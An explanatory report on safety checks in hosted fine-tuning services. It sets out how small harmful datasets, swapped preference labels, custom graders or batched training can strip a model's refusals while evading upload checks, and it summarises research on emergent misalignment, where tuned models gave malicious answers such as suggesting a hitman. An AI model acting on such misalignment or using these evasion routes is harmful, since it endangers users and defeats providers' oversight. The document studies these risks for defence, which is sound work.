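# Safety checks and trust assumptions in hosted fine-tuning services

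## How a hosted fine-tuning job runs, from upload to use

A hosted fine-tuning service trains an existing language model on a customer's examples. The customer uploads the data, the provider (the company that runs the service) trains the model on its machines, and in most cases the provider then serves the finished model over the internet. Businesses use these services to get a model that writes in their house style, sorts documents into their own categories, or stops making a mistake that careful instructions didn't fix.

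A model's developer has usually trained it to refuse harmful requests before customers fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it. The company hosting the fine-tuning service, the provider, therefore has to decide whether to inspect the data, the training run, the finished model, how people use it afterwards, or some combination of these. The provider may also be the developer, as with OpenAI, or a separate company, as when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models. What the provider can find at each stage depends on how the job runs, which varies from job to job.

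### Weights, safety training and adapters

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Brodsky, in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI*, describes parameters as "the numerical settings an AI model learns during training" and reports that one recent model, Inkling, has 975 billion of them. To generate text, a program combines the weights with the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token and repeats.

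Training changes the numbers. For a prompt x and a desired answer made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the usual measure of error, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}),

which is large when the model gives the desired tokens a low probability. The training program works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower L. This set of directions is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step that way, takes the next batch of examples and does it again. Fine-tuning is this same procedure applied to a model that already works, with far fewer examples than the original training needed.

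Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning. In its simplest form, the developer trains the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people rate highly. Both methods change the model's weights, and a later fine-tuning job can change them again.

Many services use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to avoid altering all the weights for every customer. LoRA freezes the developer's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a grid of weights W, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At a rank of 8, meaning B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. The provider can therefore store one copy of the large model and a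 small file for each customer. Freezing the developer's weights does not ensure safety, because the customer's model uses the sum, and a small addition can change how it behaves.

### One job, from account to retirement

Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer emails about returns the way its best staff do. It first needs an account, which comes with terms and permissions. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, for instance, the customer grants the company a limited licence to access, host and copy its datasets as far as the service and the law require. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, the data can stay in the customer's own storage. AWS's *CreateModelCustomizationJob*, the technical reference for starting a job there, requires the customer to name a role that lets Bedrock read the training data and write the results back. The customer can also supply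 a key to encrypt the finished model.

The retailer then turns old emails into records, each pairing a customer's message with the reply the model should learn. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires a file of at least ten lines, with one record per line in a standard structure. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. One employee could read a file that size in an afternoon.

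Next, a program checks the file's format. It can confirm that every line has the right structure and that there are enough lines, but it doesn't assess the content. That requires an upload check, typically with a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harm such as violence or hate. OpenAI's guide goes straight from upload to job creation without mentioning an upload check, but this is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't run one.

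To start the job, the retailer specifies a model, a file and a training method. The model may be one of OpenAI's own or the product of an earlier fine-tuning job. Amazon requires much the same information, and also lets the customer use logs of earlier calls to a model as training data. A retailer that had been using an untuned model for its emails could train on those logs without assembling a file by hand.

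Training usually goes through the data several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. At the end of each epoch, OpenAI saves a complete copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It keeps the last three so that the customer can go back to an earlier version if the final one has begun to memorise the examples. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a single job can leave three models that behave differently, and a safety test of the final one provides direct evidence only about that model.

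After the job finishes, OpenAI tests the resulting model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. According to Amazon's reference, its service instead provides the loss on a validation set and sample outputs at this point. The loss measures how well the model fits the customer's data, so a model that had learned a harmful task well would also have a low loss.

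If the model passes, the retailer adds the model's identifier to its own software, which starts sending emails to the model. The prompts now come from shoppers, whom the provider has never dealt with and whose messages were not in the file.

Retirement is the last stage, and the customer does not choose the date. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models being withdrawn, a tuned model's lifetime depends on that of its base model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster withdrawal. The retailer must then move to another model, with or without a new tuning job. An adapter is a correction to one set of weights and is useless with another, so a new job requires new training, and the old test results do not apply to the new model.

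### The shorter pipeline in research papers, and the term "base model"

Most experiments on the safety of fine-tuning involve far fewer steps. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard two-stage pipeline in which the provider safety-trains a model, then fine-tunes it on the user's data. The provider may filter or modify the data between the two stages. The user controls only the data, while the provider controls the algorithm and its settings.

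Huang and colleagues give two reasons not to repeat the safety training after each customer's job. Safety datasets are large, so repeating the training for every request would cost too much, and it might also undo some of the customisation the customer paid for. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), who introduce the *SafeTuneBed* toolkit for comparing defences, point out that a provider that skips this step implicitly assumes the model will keep refusing harmful requests after the customer's training.

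The short pipeline suits an experiment because it isolates the effect of the data, but it omits the test that OpenAI runs between training and deployment. An experiment that uses it can therefore show that a certain mixture of records made a model harmful, but not whether a commercial service would have released that model.

Inconsistent terminology makes the comparison harder. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues use "base model" for a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone may download), that has had no safety training. They chose this version so that they could do the safety training themselves, with 1,000 examples over 50 epochs, and then see how it held up during 20 epochs of training on 1,000 user records. Hossain and colleagues use "base chat" for a model that has already had both instruction training and RLHF. OpenAI uses "base model" for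 GPT-4.1, a finished commercial product that already has safety training.

In hosted services, the base model is the model a job starts from, and it has usually had safety training already. A reader who applied the first sense of the term to OpenAI's guide would wrongly conclude that customers start with a raw model that has no trained refusals for fine-tuning to weaken.

### What each training method gives the provider to check

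The retailer's file of emails and replies is an example of data for supervised fine-tuning, the default method at OpenAI. This method is the easiest for a reviewer to check because the file contains all the answers the customer wants the model to imitate. Reading the file does not establish how the model will respond to other prompts.

In preference tuning, each record has a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. The most common method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the model the job started from. An insulting reply to a shopper can belong in such a file as the answer to avoid. Swapping the two labels in every record keeps the same words but trains the model to be insulting. A classifier that scores the text and ignores the labels will give both files the same score.

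In reinforcement tuning, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, but no answers. The grader is a program or a second model that scores what the model being trained writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A harmless job and a harmful one could both use ordinary shoppers' questions as prompts and differ only in what the grader rewards, so the provider has to examine the grader to check the job in advance. The provider can also check the model's answers while the job runs, since they are written on its machines.

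Besides ordinary fine-tuning, Amazon's reference lists continued pre-training and distillation. Continued pre-training uses running text without prompts, so there are no question-and-answer pairs to inspect. In distillation, a larger model writes answers and a smaller one learns to imitate them. OpenAI describes a manual version in which the customer collects outputs from GPT-4.1, keeps those that meet its criteria and trains GPT-4.1 mini on them. The customer still chooses which answers to keep, even though a safety-trained model wrote them.

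### Training one call at a time

The steps above apply when the customer submits a job and waits. With Tinker, a service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, the customer instead writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, and the company's machines do only the heavy computation, according to *Tinker*, the introduction to the service's documentation. The service trains only LoRA adapters, not the full set of weights.

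The customer runs the job mainly through four calls. The customer uses `forward_backward` to send a batch of examples, already converted to tokens, and the server computes the gradient. Calling `optim_step` makes the server update the adapter. The customer can then call `sample` to generate text from the current model, or `save_state` to store a checkpoint. A loop on the customer's computer determines what to send next, possibly based on what the model has just written. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) presents the customer's control over the data and training loop as the attraction of the design.

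This makes it harder for a provider to check the data. The provider receives the tokens and can turn them back into text, but they arrive in batches, and there may never be a complete file. A batch that looks harmless alone may belong to a set that does not. The provider also may not know what a batch is for. According to *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines Lab's reference for these calls, a customer can define a custom loss function and run it on their own computer. Of that function's inputs, only the target tokens and their weights (here, numbers that set how much each token counts) go to the server. In reinforcement tuning at OpenAI, the provider could read the grader, but a Tinker customer does not have to share the equivalent function.

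There is also no obvious point at which to run the pre-release test. According to the reference, a customer can save the current weights and get a connection for sampling from them with one call after any training step. Reinforcement learning needs this because the model has to write answers while it trains, but it also lets customers use the model before training ends. Thinking Machines could scan batches as they arrive or test saved checkpoints. To test checkpoints, it would have to choose among perhaps hundreds of versions, a choice it would not face if each job had a definite end.

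The design also breaks an assumption of the two-stage research pipeline, in which Huang and colleagues give the user no control over the training process or its settings. On Tinker, the user controls nearly all of it. Thinking Machines sells the service on the terms that its machines do "the exact computation you specified". A defence that requires the provider to alter the training procedure, for example by mixing in safety examples, would conflict with those terms.

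The documentation of Baseten, another hosting company, lists calls with the same names and functions as Tinker's. Together AI's *API Reference* describes server software built on the same pattern, with the option of training all the weights.

### The market in December 2026

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. From 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last date for everyone else was originally 6 January 2027, but OpenAI has since moved it to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist that quotes OpenAI's notice.

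OpenAI's deprecation list gives dates for the wind-down but no reason. Tessl, a software company, reported on its blog that OpenAI had explained the decision in an email to developers. Tessl's heading for the explanation was that frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning. Nothing in either source indicates that the closure was a safety measure.

Existing tuned models will keep running only for a short time. OpenAI's guide lists three models from the GPT-4.1 family for supervised tuning. The smallest had a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters gives 14 January 2027 for the other two. If tuned versions shut down on the same dates, as OpenAI's rule implies, a retailer that starts a job on the last permitted day can use the result for about a month.

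*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a February 2026 post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that current customers could continue training these two older OpenAI models, but only on Microsoft's platform. For these customers, Microsoft is the host; OpenAI developed the models but does not run the service. Amazon still offers fine-tuning, continued pre-training and distillation, according to an August 2026 version of its reference.

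Thinking Machines' Tinker began with 14 text-only models from two families, Qwen and Llama. The company says it has since added more than 20, and that the models now range from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Most come from other developers, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) announced in July an open-weight model of the company's own that customers can tune on Tinker, which makes the company both developer and provider. Customers can also download what they have trained. OpenAI's platform, which runs a 13-category test, will soon take its last jobs, while Tinker, which has no fixed point at which to run such a test, is adding models.

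## Why training on customer data can weaken a model's safety

When a retailer fine-tunes a model, the training loss does not measure whether the model still refuses to write a phishing email. The model will keep refusing only if the training happens not to change that behavior.

Researchers have found three ways that training on customer data can weaken a model's safety. The data may contain harmful answers, which the model learns to imitate. Training on only ordinary answers can also make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Finally, training on one narrow kind of bad work, such as insecure code, can lead the model to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

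### Ten harmful examples

The problem became widely known through an experiment in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's recommended training code. They trained for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with harmful answers from an existing Anthropic dataset. The ten-example job at OpenAI cost less than $0.20.

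The test used 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. None appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
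| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the user's message.

Training GPT-3.5 on ten examples raised the number of answers with the highest harmfulness score from about 6 to 293 out of 330. Another ninety examples added little. For Llama, the ten examples fit in a single batch, so five epochs updated the weights only five times. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, but Qi and colleagues concluded that this training had changed the models only superficially.

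The GPT-3.5 figures describe OpenAI's service in 2023. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publication and expected it might add protections, and OpenAI now tests finished models before release. The experiment still showed that a customer can weaken a model's safety through a hosted service, without direct access to the weights. Stanford HAI (2024), in a policy brief on the work, concluded that fine-tuning interfaces bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

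### Damage from ordinary data

The lower half of the table matters more for honest customers. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one epoch on Alpaca, the number of GPT-3.5 answers given the top harmfulness score rose from about 18 to 105. Training on ten harmful examples did far more damage, but a customer who trains on Alpaca has done nothing wrong and has no reason to check for harmful answers.

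In both models, safety declined more consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. Harmfulness generally rose further when Qi and colleagues trained Llama on Alpaca with a higher learning rate (larger updates) and smaller batches than Meta recommends. Training for more epochs did not reliably increase harmfulness, possibly because the overfitted model had become worse at answering anything.

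Why should harmless answers do this? A common explanation is conflict between gradients. Let L be the loss on the customer's records and R the loss on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. A training step of size η moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L, and for a small step the loss on refusals changes by about

ΔR ≈ −η ∇R · ∇L.

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and R rises, so every step that fits the customer's data better makes refusals less likely. An instruction dataset in which every request gets a helpful answer could plausibly have this effect. Qi and colleagues suggest much the same explanation in words, describing a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and mention simple forgetting as an alternative.

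Later work has found the same weakness but has not settled its cause. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety can collapse after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples. They reject gradient conflict as the main explanation and favour another, discussed below. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that accept audio.

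### Insecure code and malicious answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger failure. It first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published it with further experiments the following January. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant replies with code that has a security hole, without comment or warning.

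The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. The researchers also asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and some of its answers were unexpectedly harmful. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one answer suggested a hitman. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and, separately, for coherence. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers and counted those scoring below 30 for agreement with human values as misaligned. By this measure, the tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original 0%. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, part of a model family that OpenAI's remaining customers can still tune. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

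Three control conditions narrow down the cause. Training on secure code for the same kind of request did not produce the broad misalignment, so coding data alone is not to blame. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either. The third control used equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, and the misalignment again did not appear. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalizes from the malicious intent implied when an assistant inserts security holes without telling the user.

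The model that Qi and colleagues trained on ten harmful examples complied with harmful requests. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, but gave malicious answers to innocent questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-14B after training it on risky financial advice. The model's answers to harmless questions became misaligned, but testing it on StrongReject, a standard set of harmful requests, showed no strong sign of trouble. A provider that tested only for refusals could pass such a model.

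Training on wrong answers can cause broad misalignment even when the data contains no code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while training on correct answers did not. The researchers also caused it through reinforcement learning, by training the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice, a method that would not require a customer to upload any bad answers.

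Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data causes misalignment by varying the share of bad records in datasets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it took 75%. Few businesses would probably have a file that was even a quarter wrong, so accidental misalignment seems less likely than the headline rates suggest. Language models also generated nearly all of these datasets. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

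Training data need not be malicious or even wrong to weaken a model's safety. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. Among coherent answers, 5.88% and 4.52% respectively counted as misaligned, comparable to some rates other researchers had reported for models trained on insecure code. But for the aesthetic data, the judge excluded 282 of 1,200 answers as incoherent. With almost a quarter of the answers incoherent, it is hard to tell whether the misaligned ones reflect malice or general damage to the model.

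### Which models are vulnerable

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but found that the effect varies between models. They also tested 12 open-weight models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, scoring over a million answers. Only two showed the effect consistently when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, as Betley and colleagues had also found. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code has the effect only in the variants specialised for programming.

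The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the problem. They replaced the usual handful of questions with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and removed items from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they compared the rate before tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′:

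Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that misbehaved on 10% of items before training and 37% after would score 0.27/0.90, or 0.30. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Llama-3.3-70B 0.306, four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families around 0.2, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between score and model size. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and the behaviour of these control models barely changed.

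Two findings indicate that susceptibility grows with model size, and one indicates that it doesn't. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset, and their eight models differ in much besides size, so their result does not refute a trend within a model family. For a provider, the disagreement matters less than how widely susceptibility varies between models, which makes results on one model a poor guide to another.

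Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B scored near zero because their LoRA adapter reached the attention components, which move information between tokens, in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. A different adapter, or training all the weights, might give a different result. The score therefore may not show progress in making models robust, even though the two newest models in the comparison scored lowest.

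### What changes inside the model

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of a model. Betley and colleagues cite work in which researchers manipulated refusals by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, along a single direction. Guo and colleagues measured Fisher information, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities react to small changes in its weights. They found that only a few directions of weight change mattered much for safety behaviour. After training on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity had risen again in components near the model's output. They interpret this as a disruption of the path that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. They also found that a few safety examples could restore refusals, which suggests that the model could still recognise harmful requests.

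A related idea is that safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(y₁ … y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1}).

Suppose safety training cut the probability of a compliant opening word from 90% to 1% but left the probability of each later word, given the words before it, unchanged. The model would look safe, but fine-tuning that restored the first probability to 90% would make the full harmful answer 90 times as likely. Rao and colleagues summarise 2024 work by Qi and others as showing that safety training primarily affects the first few tokens. They say this explains why models tend to continue a harmful answer once someone else has supplied its opening. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists this among the leading explanations for why harmless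 data can damage safety, along with the finding that safety is located in sparse regions of the weights. The effect on the first few tokens would also explain why Llama's safety weakened so quickly, after five updates.

Ten fine-tuning examples cannot contain answers to 330 new harmful requests in 11 categories, so the model must have learned the harmful content in its original training. On this view, safety training hid harmful knowledge and fine-tuning brought it back. Rao and colleagues describe a stronger version, due to Ji and others, in which models are "elastic" and tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, more strongly when the model and its data are larger. However, there is little evidence on whether the models have this knowledge, because Qi and colleagues' judge rated whether answers broke the usage policies, and instructions that would never work can still break them.

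None of this explains emergent misalignment very well. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing harmful requests, and their misalignment appeared in answers to questions that no model would refuse. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong advice misaligned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as badly as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a Qwen model that had only been pre-trained. A method that perfectly preserved a model's refusals might therefore not prevent this problem.

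The leading account is that training shifts a model's internal representations towards a bad character. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many components, some of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad data, then added or subtracted each one while the model was running. The most effective, which they named "toxic persona", is active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models. They propose that a model learns many characters in pre-training, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to lower the loss on malicious records but also brings out that character's other behaviours.

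The researchers intervened on the component and saw behaviour change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow tuning shifts activations in similar ways on training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They could also use a model's activations before tuning to predict its scores on particular questions afterwards, so part of the vulnerability exists before the customer tunes the model. By contrast, Rao and colleagues found that abrupt turns in adapter weights, which earlier researchers had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

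The evidence that further training can repair a model is also weaker than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all measured misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code by training it on 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that the original change was shallow. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the lengths. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after later training on good data, the bad behaviour can still reappear when a prompt contains the right cue.

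### Why a good score on the customer's task proves little

A retailer would normally test its tuned model on returns emails it had kept out of the training file. That test contains no requests for malware or questions about ruling the world, so two models could get the same score for their emails and behave quite differently on everything else.

Broader tests of ability don't help much in detecting the loss of safety either. Guo and colleagues found that general usefulness fell only mildly while safety collapsed. Domingues and colleagues tested their tuned models on knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and the average scores of six of the eight stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the six, despite having the second-largest shift towards misbehaviour. Qwen3-8B's average rose by a point, though it scored 0.236 on the misalignment measure.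 Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points, so its lower ability may explain some of its apparent misalignment.

When the training data is harmful or subtly wrong, doing well at the task can even be a bad sign, because learning the task is what causes the damage. Zhang and colleagues tried various learning schedules to find a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. Schreiber and Goldstein are more hopeful. In their experiments with medical data, stopping training early kept the model from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because their model was still improving at its task after misalignment set in. In either case, customers can't tell from their own task scores when to stop.

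### What the upload can reveal

A content check may catch explicit harmful answers in an upload, but the Alpaca and Dolly datasets contain nothing comparable to flag. A provider that rejected ordinary helpful answers would lose most of its customers.

Insecure code is hard to screen for. A moderation classifier that looks for hate or violence isn't designed to detect a badly set file permission. A tool that looks for security holes might catch it, but would also flag the classroom version, which did not produce the effect. To tell the two apart, a check has to read the request together with the answer and judge whether the user wanted insecure code. Some data may contain nothing a reader could notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes misalignment passing from one model to another through lists of numbers, even after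 the researchers had removed 666, 911 and others with bad associations.

The safety of a tuned model also depends on the training settings and the base model. Qi and colleagues produced a more harmful model from the same Alpaca records by changing the learning rate and batch size, and the 13 datasets that badly affected Ministral-3-14B left Qwen3.8-27B almost unchanged. A provider that finds no harmful content in an upload has therefore ruled out only one cause of an unsafe tuned model.

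## What the provider assumes about customers and model developers

A provider can't establish that a tuned model will be safe by checking the uploaded file, so it also relies on assumptions about who the customer is and what they intend. If another company made the base model, the provider also assumes that company did its safety training well. Research papers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they can do and what the defender can do about it. Contracts address the same matter by assigning responsibilities to each party.

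### The standard threat model

Huang and colleagues wrote out a threat model for harmful fine-tuning because earlier papers had left theirs implicit. The customer uploads n records. A share p of them, called the harmful ratio, is harmful, and the rest are ordinary examples of the customer's task. The ratio can be zero, so the threat model also covers datasets like Alpaca, which contained nothing harmful but still weakened refusals in models fine-tuned on it.

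As in the two-stage pipeline, the customer controls only the file, and the provider controls everything else, from safety training and filtering to deployment. The provider also has two datasets, one of harmful questions with safe answers and one of harmful questions with harmful answers. The harmful answers must differ from the customer's, since testing a defence on an attack used to build it would show little about whether it works on new ones.

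Huang and colleagues set two goals for the provider. The tuned model should stay harmless even after substantial training, and it should do the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence. The second goal is needed because a provider could meet the first by rejecting every job.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence under almost the same threat model. It defines a harmful record as a harmful prompt with an answer that complies, which excludes some damaging data. By this definition, p is 0 for the insecure-code dataset, because its prompts were ordinary programming requests, and for a file of subtly wrong answers to innocent health questions.

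The ratio also says nothing about the size of the file. Nguyen and colleagues kept p at 20% and trained on increasing numbers of records, mostly maths problems. The models got better at maths and also more harmful. At 20%, a file of 1,000 records contains 200 harmful ones and a file of 10,000 contains 2,000, so a provider that accepted any file below a fixed percentage would be treating very different jobs alike. (Larger files may also mean more training steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the count of harmful records alone is responsible.)

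### Where real services differ

OpenAI did the safety training on the models it tunes, but a company that hosts other developers' models usually did not. When Amazon or Thinking Machines' Tinker offers a Qwen model, Alibaba has already decided what the model should refuse. The host may not have the data Alibaba used, in which case it would have to build its own set of refusals to repeat or reinforce the training. It could do this with an open-weight model, but customers who chose the model by name might not want an altered version. It is therefore mostly up to the developer to apply defences that make the original safety training more durable.

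Tinker customers also write the training loop, so they can weaken a model through their settings as well as their data. A threat model that describes the customer only by p cannot represent those settings.

Filtering depends partly on what the contract permits. Thinking Machines Lab may review customers' content, automatically or by hand, and may remove it, but it promises not to use that content to develop or improve its technologies. Read literally, the promise would prevent the company from training a better moderation classifier on the harmful uploads it had caught. It would have to get its examples of harmful data from somewhere else, as the threat model already assumes.

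The papers are less consistent about deployment. Huang and colleagues assume the tuned model stays on the provider's server, while Nguyen and colleagues say the provider releases it to the user. A provider that serves the model can withdraw it after a complaint. Thinking Machines lets customers download the weights of certain open models along with their own modifications, and it can't withdraw a downloaded copy.

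### Honest, careless and malicious customers

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example uploads carefully chosen emails with nothing harmful in them, but training on them weakens the model's refusals. An identity check would confirm that the customer is a retailer, and the provider would have no grounds to suspend its account because it has complied with the contract. None of these measures would reveal the weakened refusals. With an honest customer, the provider has to rely on technical checks, and it would find nothing to remove by checking the upload.

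A careless retailer might export five years of emails without reading them. The emails could include an employee's insults to a shopper, or a thread in which someone persuaded staff to explain how to get a refund without returning the goods. Huang and colleagues consider accidental uploads more common than deliberate ones, though they give no figures. They note that some of these customers cannot inspect their data, and a contract that makes the customer responsible for the file doesn't change that. An upload check might help if its error message identifies the bad records, since a careless customer has good reason to remove them.

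A malicious customer may want a model that will help with fraud or malware. Huang and colleagues also describe a customer who wants to frame the provider by uploading harmful data, prompting the tuned model for harmful answers, and then pointing out that the answers came from the provider's servers. In their view, the provider could not deny liability.

That seems too strong where there is a contract like Anthropic's for its models on Bedrock, published in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims arising from data the customer provided, or from breaches of certain use rules, and pay any resulting judgment. A customer who set out to frame Anthropic could therefore end up paying the judgment. But this protection depends on Anthropic being able to find the customer and collect the money, and it does not apply to the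 extent that Anthropic's own violation of the law gave rise to the claim.

A provider can find a customer only if it knows who they are. Thinking Machines requires accurate account information, and anyone who signs up for an organisation must warrant that they have the authority to do so. Anthropic's terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Amazon can email questions to the address on the account and suspend a customer who doesn't reply. These clauses give the companies a right to ask, often after something has already looked wrong, but don't establish who a customer is before the first job.

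Suspension works best against customers who still depend on the service. Thinking Machines can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer is breaking its acceptable use policy, or that the use could expose the company or others to liability. This would be serious for a retailer whose support desk runs on the service, but someone who opened an account for a single job and has already downloaded the model loses very little. If the company terminates the agreement because of a breach, the customer also loses the usual 30 days to export stored data and weights, which matters only if they haven't already exported them.

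Contract terms may prevent some misuse even without enforcement. Klyman argues in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that most companies and individual users are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even when nobody is checking. This is plausible for honest or careless customers, but it gives little reassurance about someone who signs up intending to break the rules.

The provider usually cannot tell from a file whether the customer included a harmful record by accident or on purpose. The record is the same either way, and so is its effect on the model. The customer's intention matters afterwards, when the provider decides whether to send back a list of bad records or close the account.

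### What the contracts say about responsibility

Thinking Machines and Amazon both make the customer responsible, but for different things. Thinking Machines makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its datasets are suitable for its purposes and that their use is lawful and respects other people's rights. The company accepts no responsibility or liability to the customer for the creation of the tuned model.

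AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* holds customers responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for the content it generates. If a shopper provokes a retailer's model into writing something abusive, the retailer is responsible for both the shopper's message and the reply. The page does not mention training files or tuned models. Answers from a tuned model presumably count as generated content, but the rule doesn't establish whether anyone at Amazon examined the data used to tune it.

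Thinking Machines reserves a "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, and Amazon says it "may use" automated abuse detection. This wording lets either company run extensive checks or very few without breaking its terms. It also makes it harder for a customer to argue that the host should have caught a problem. An outsider can't tell from either clause whether a check takes place.

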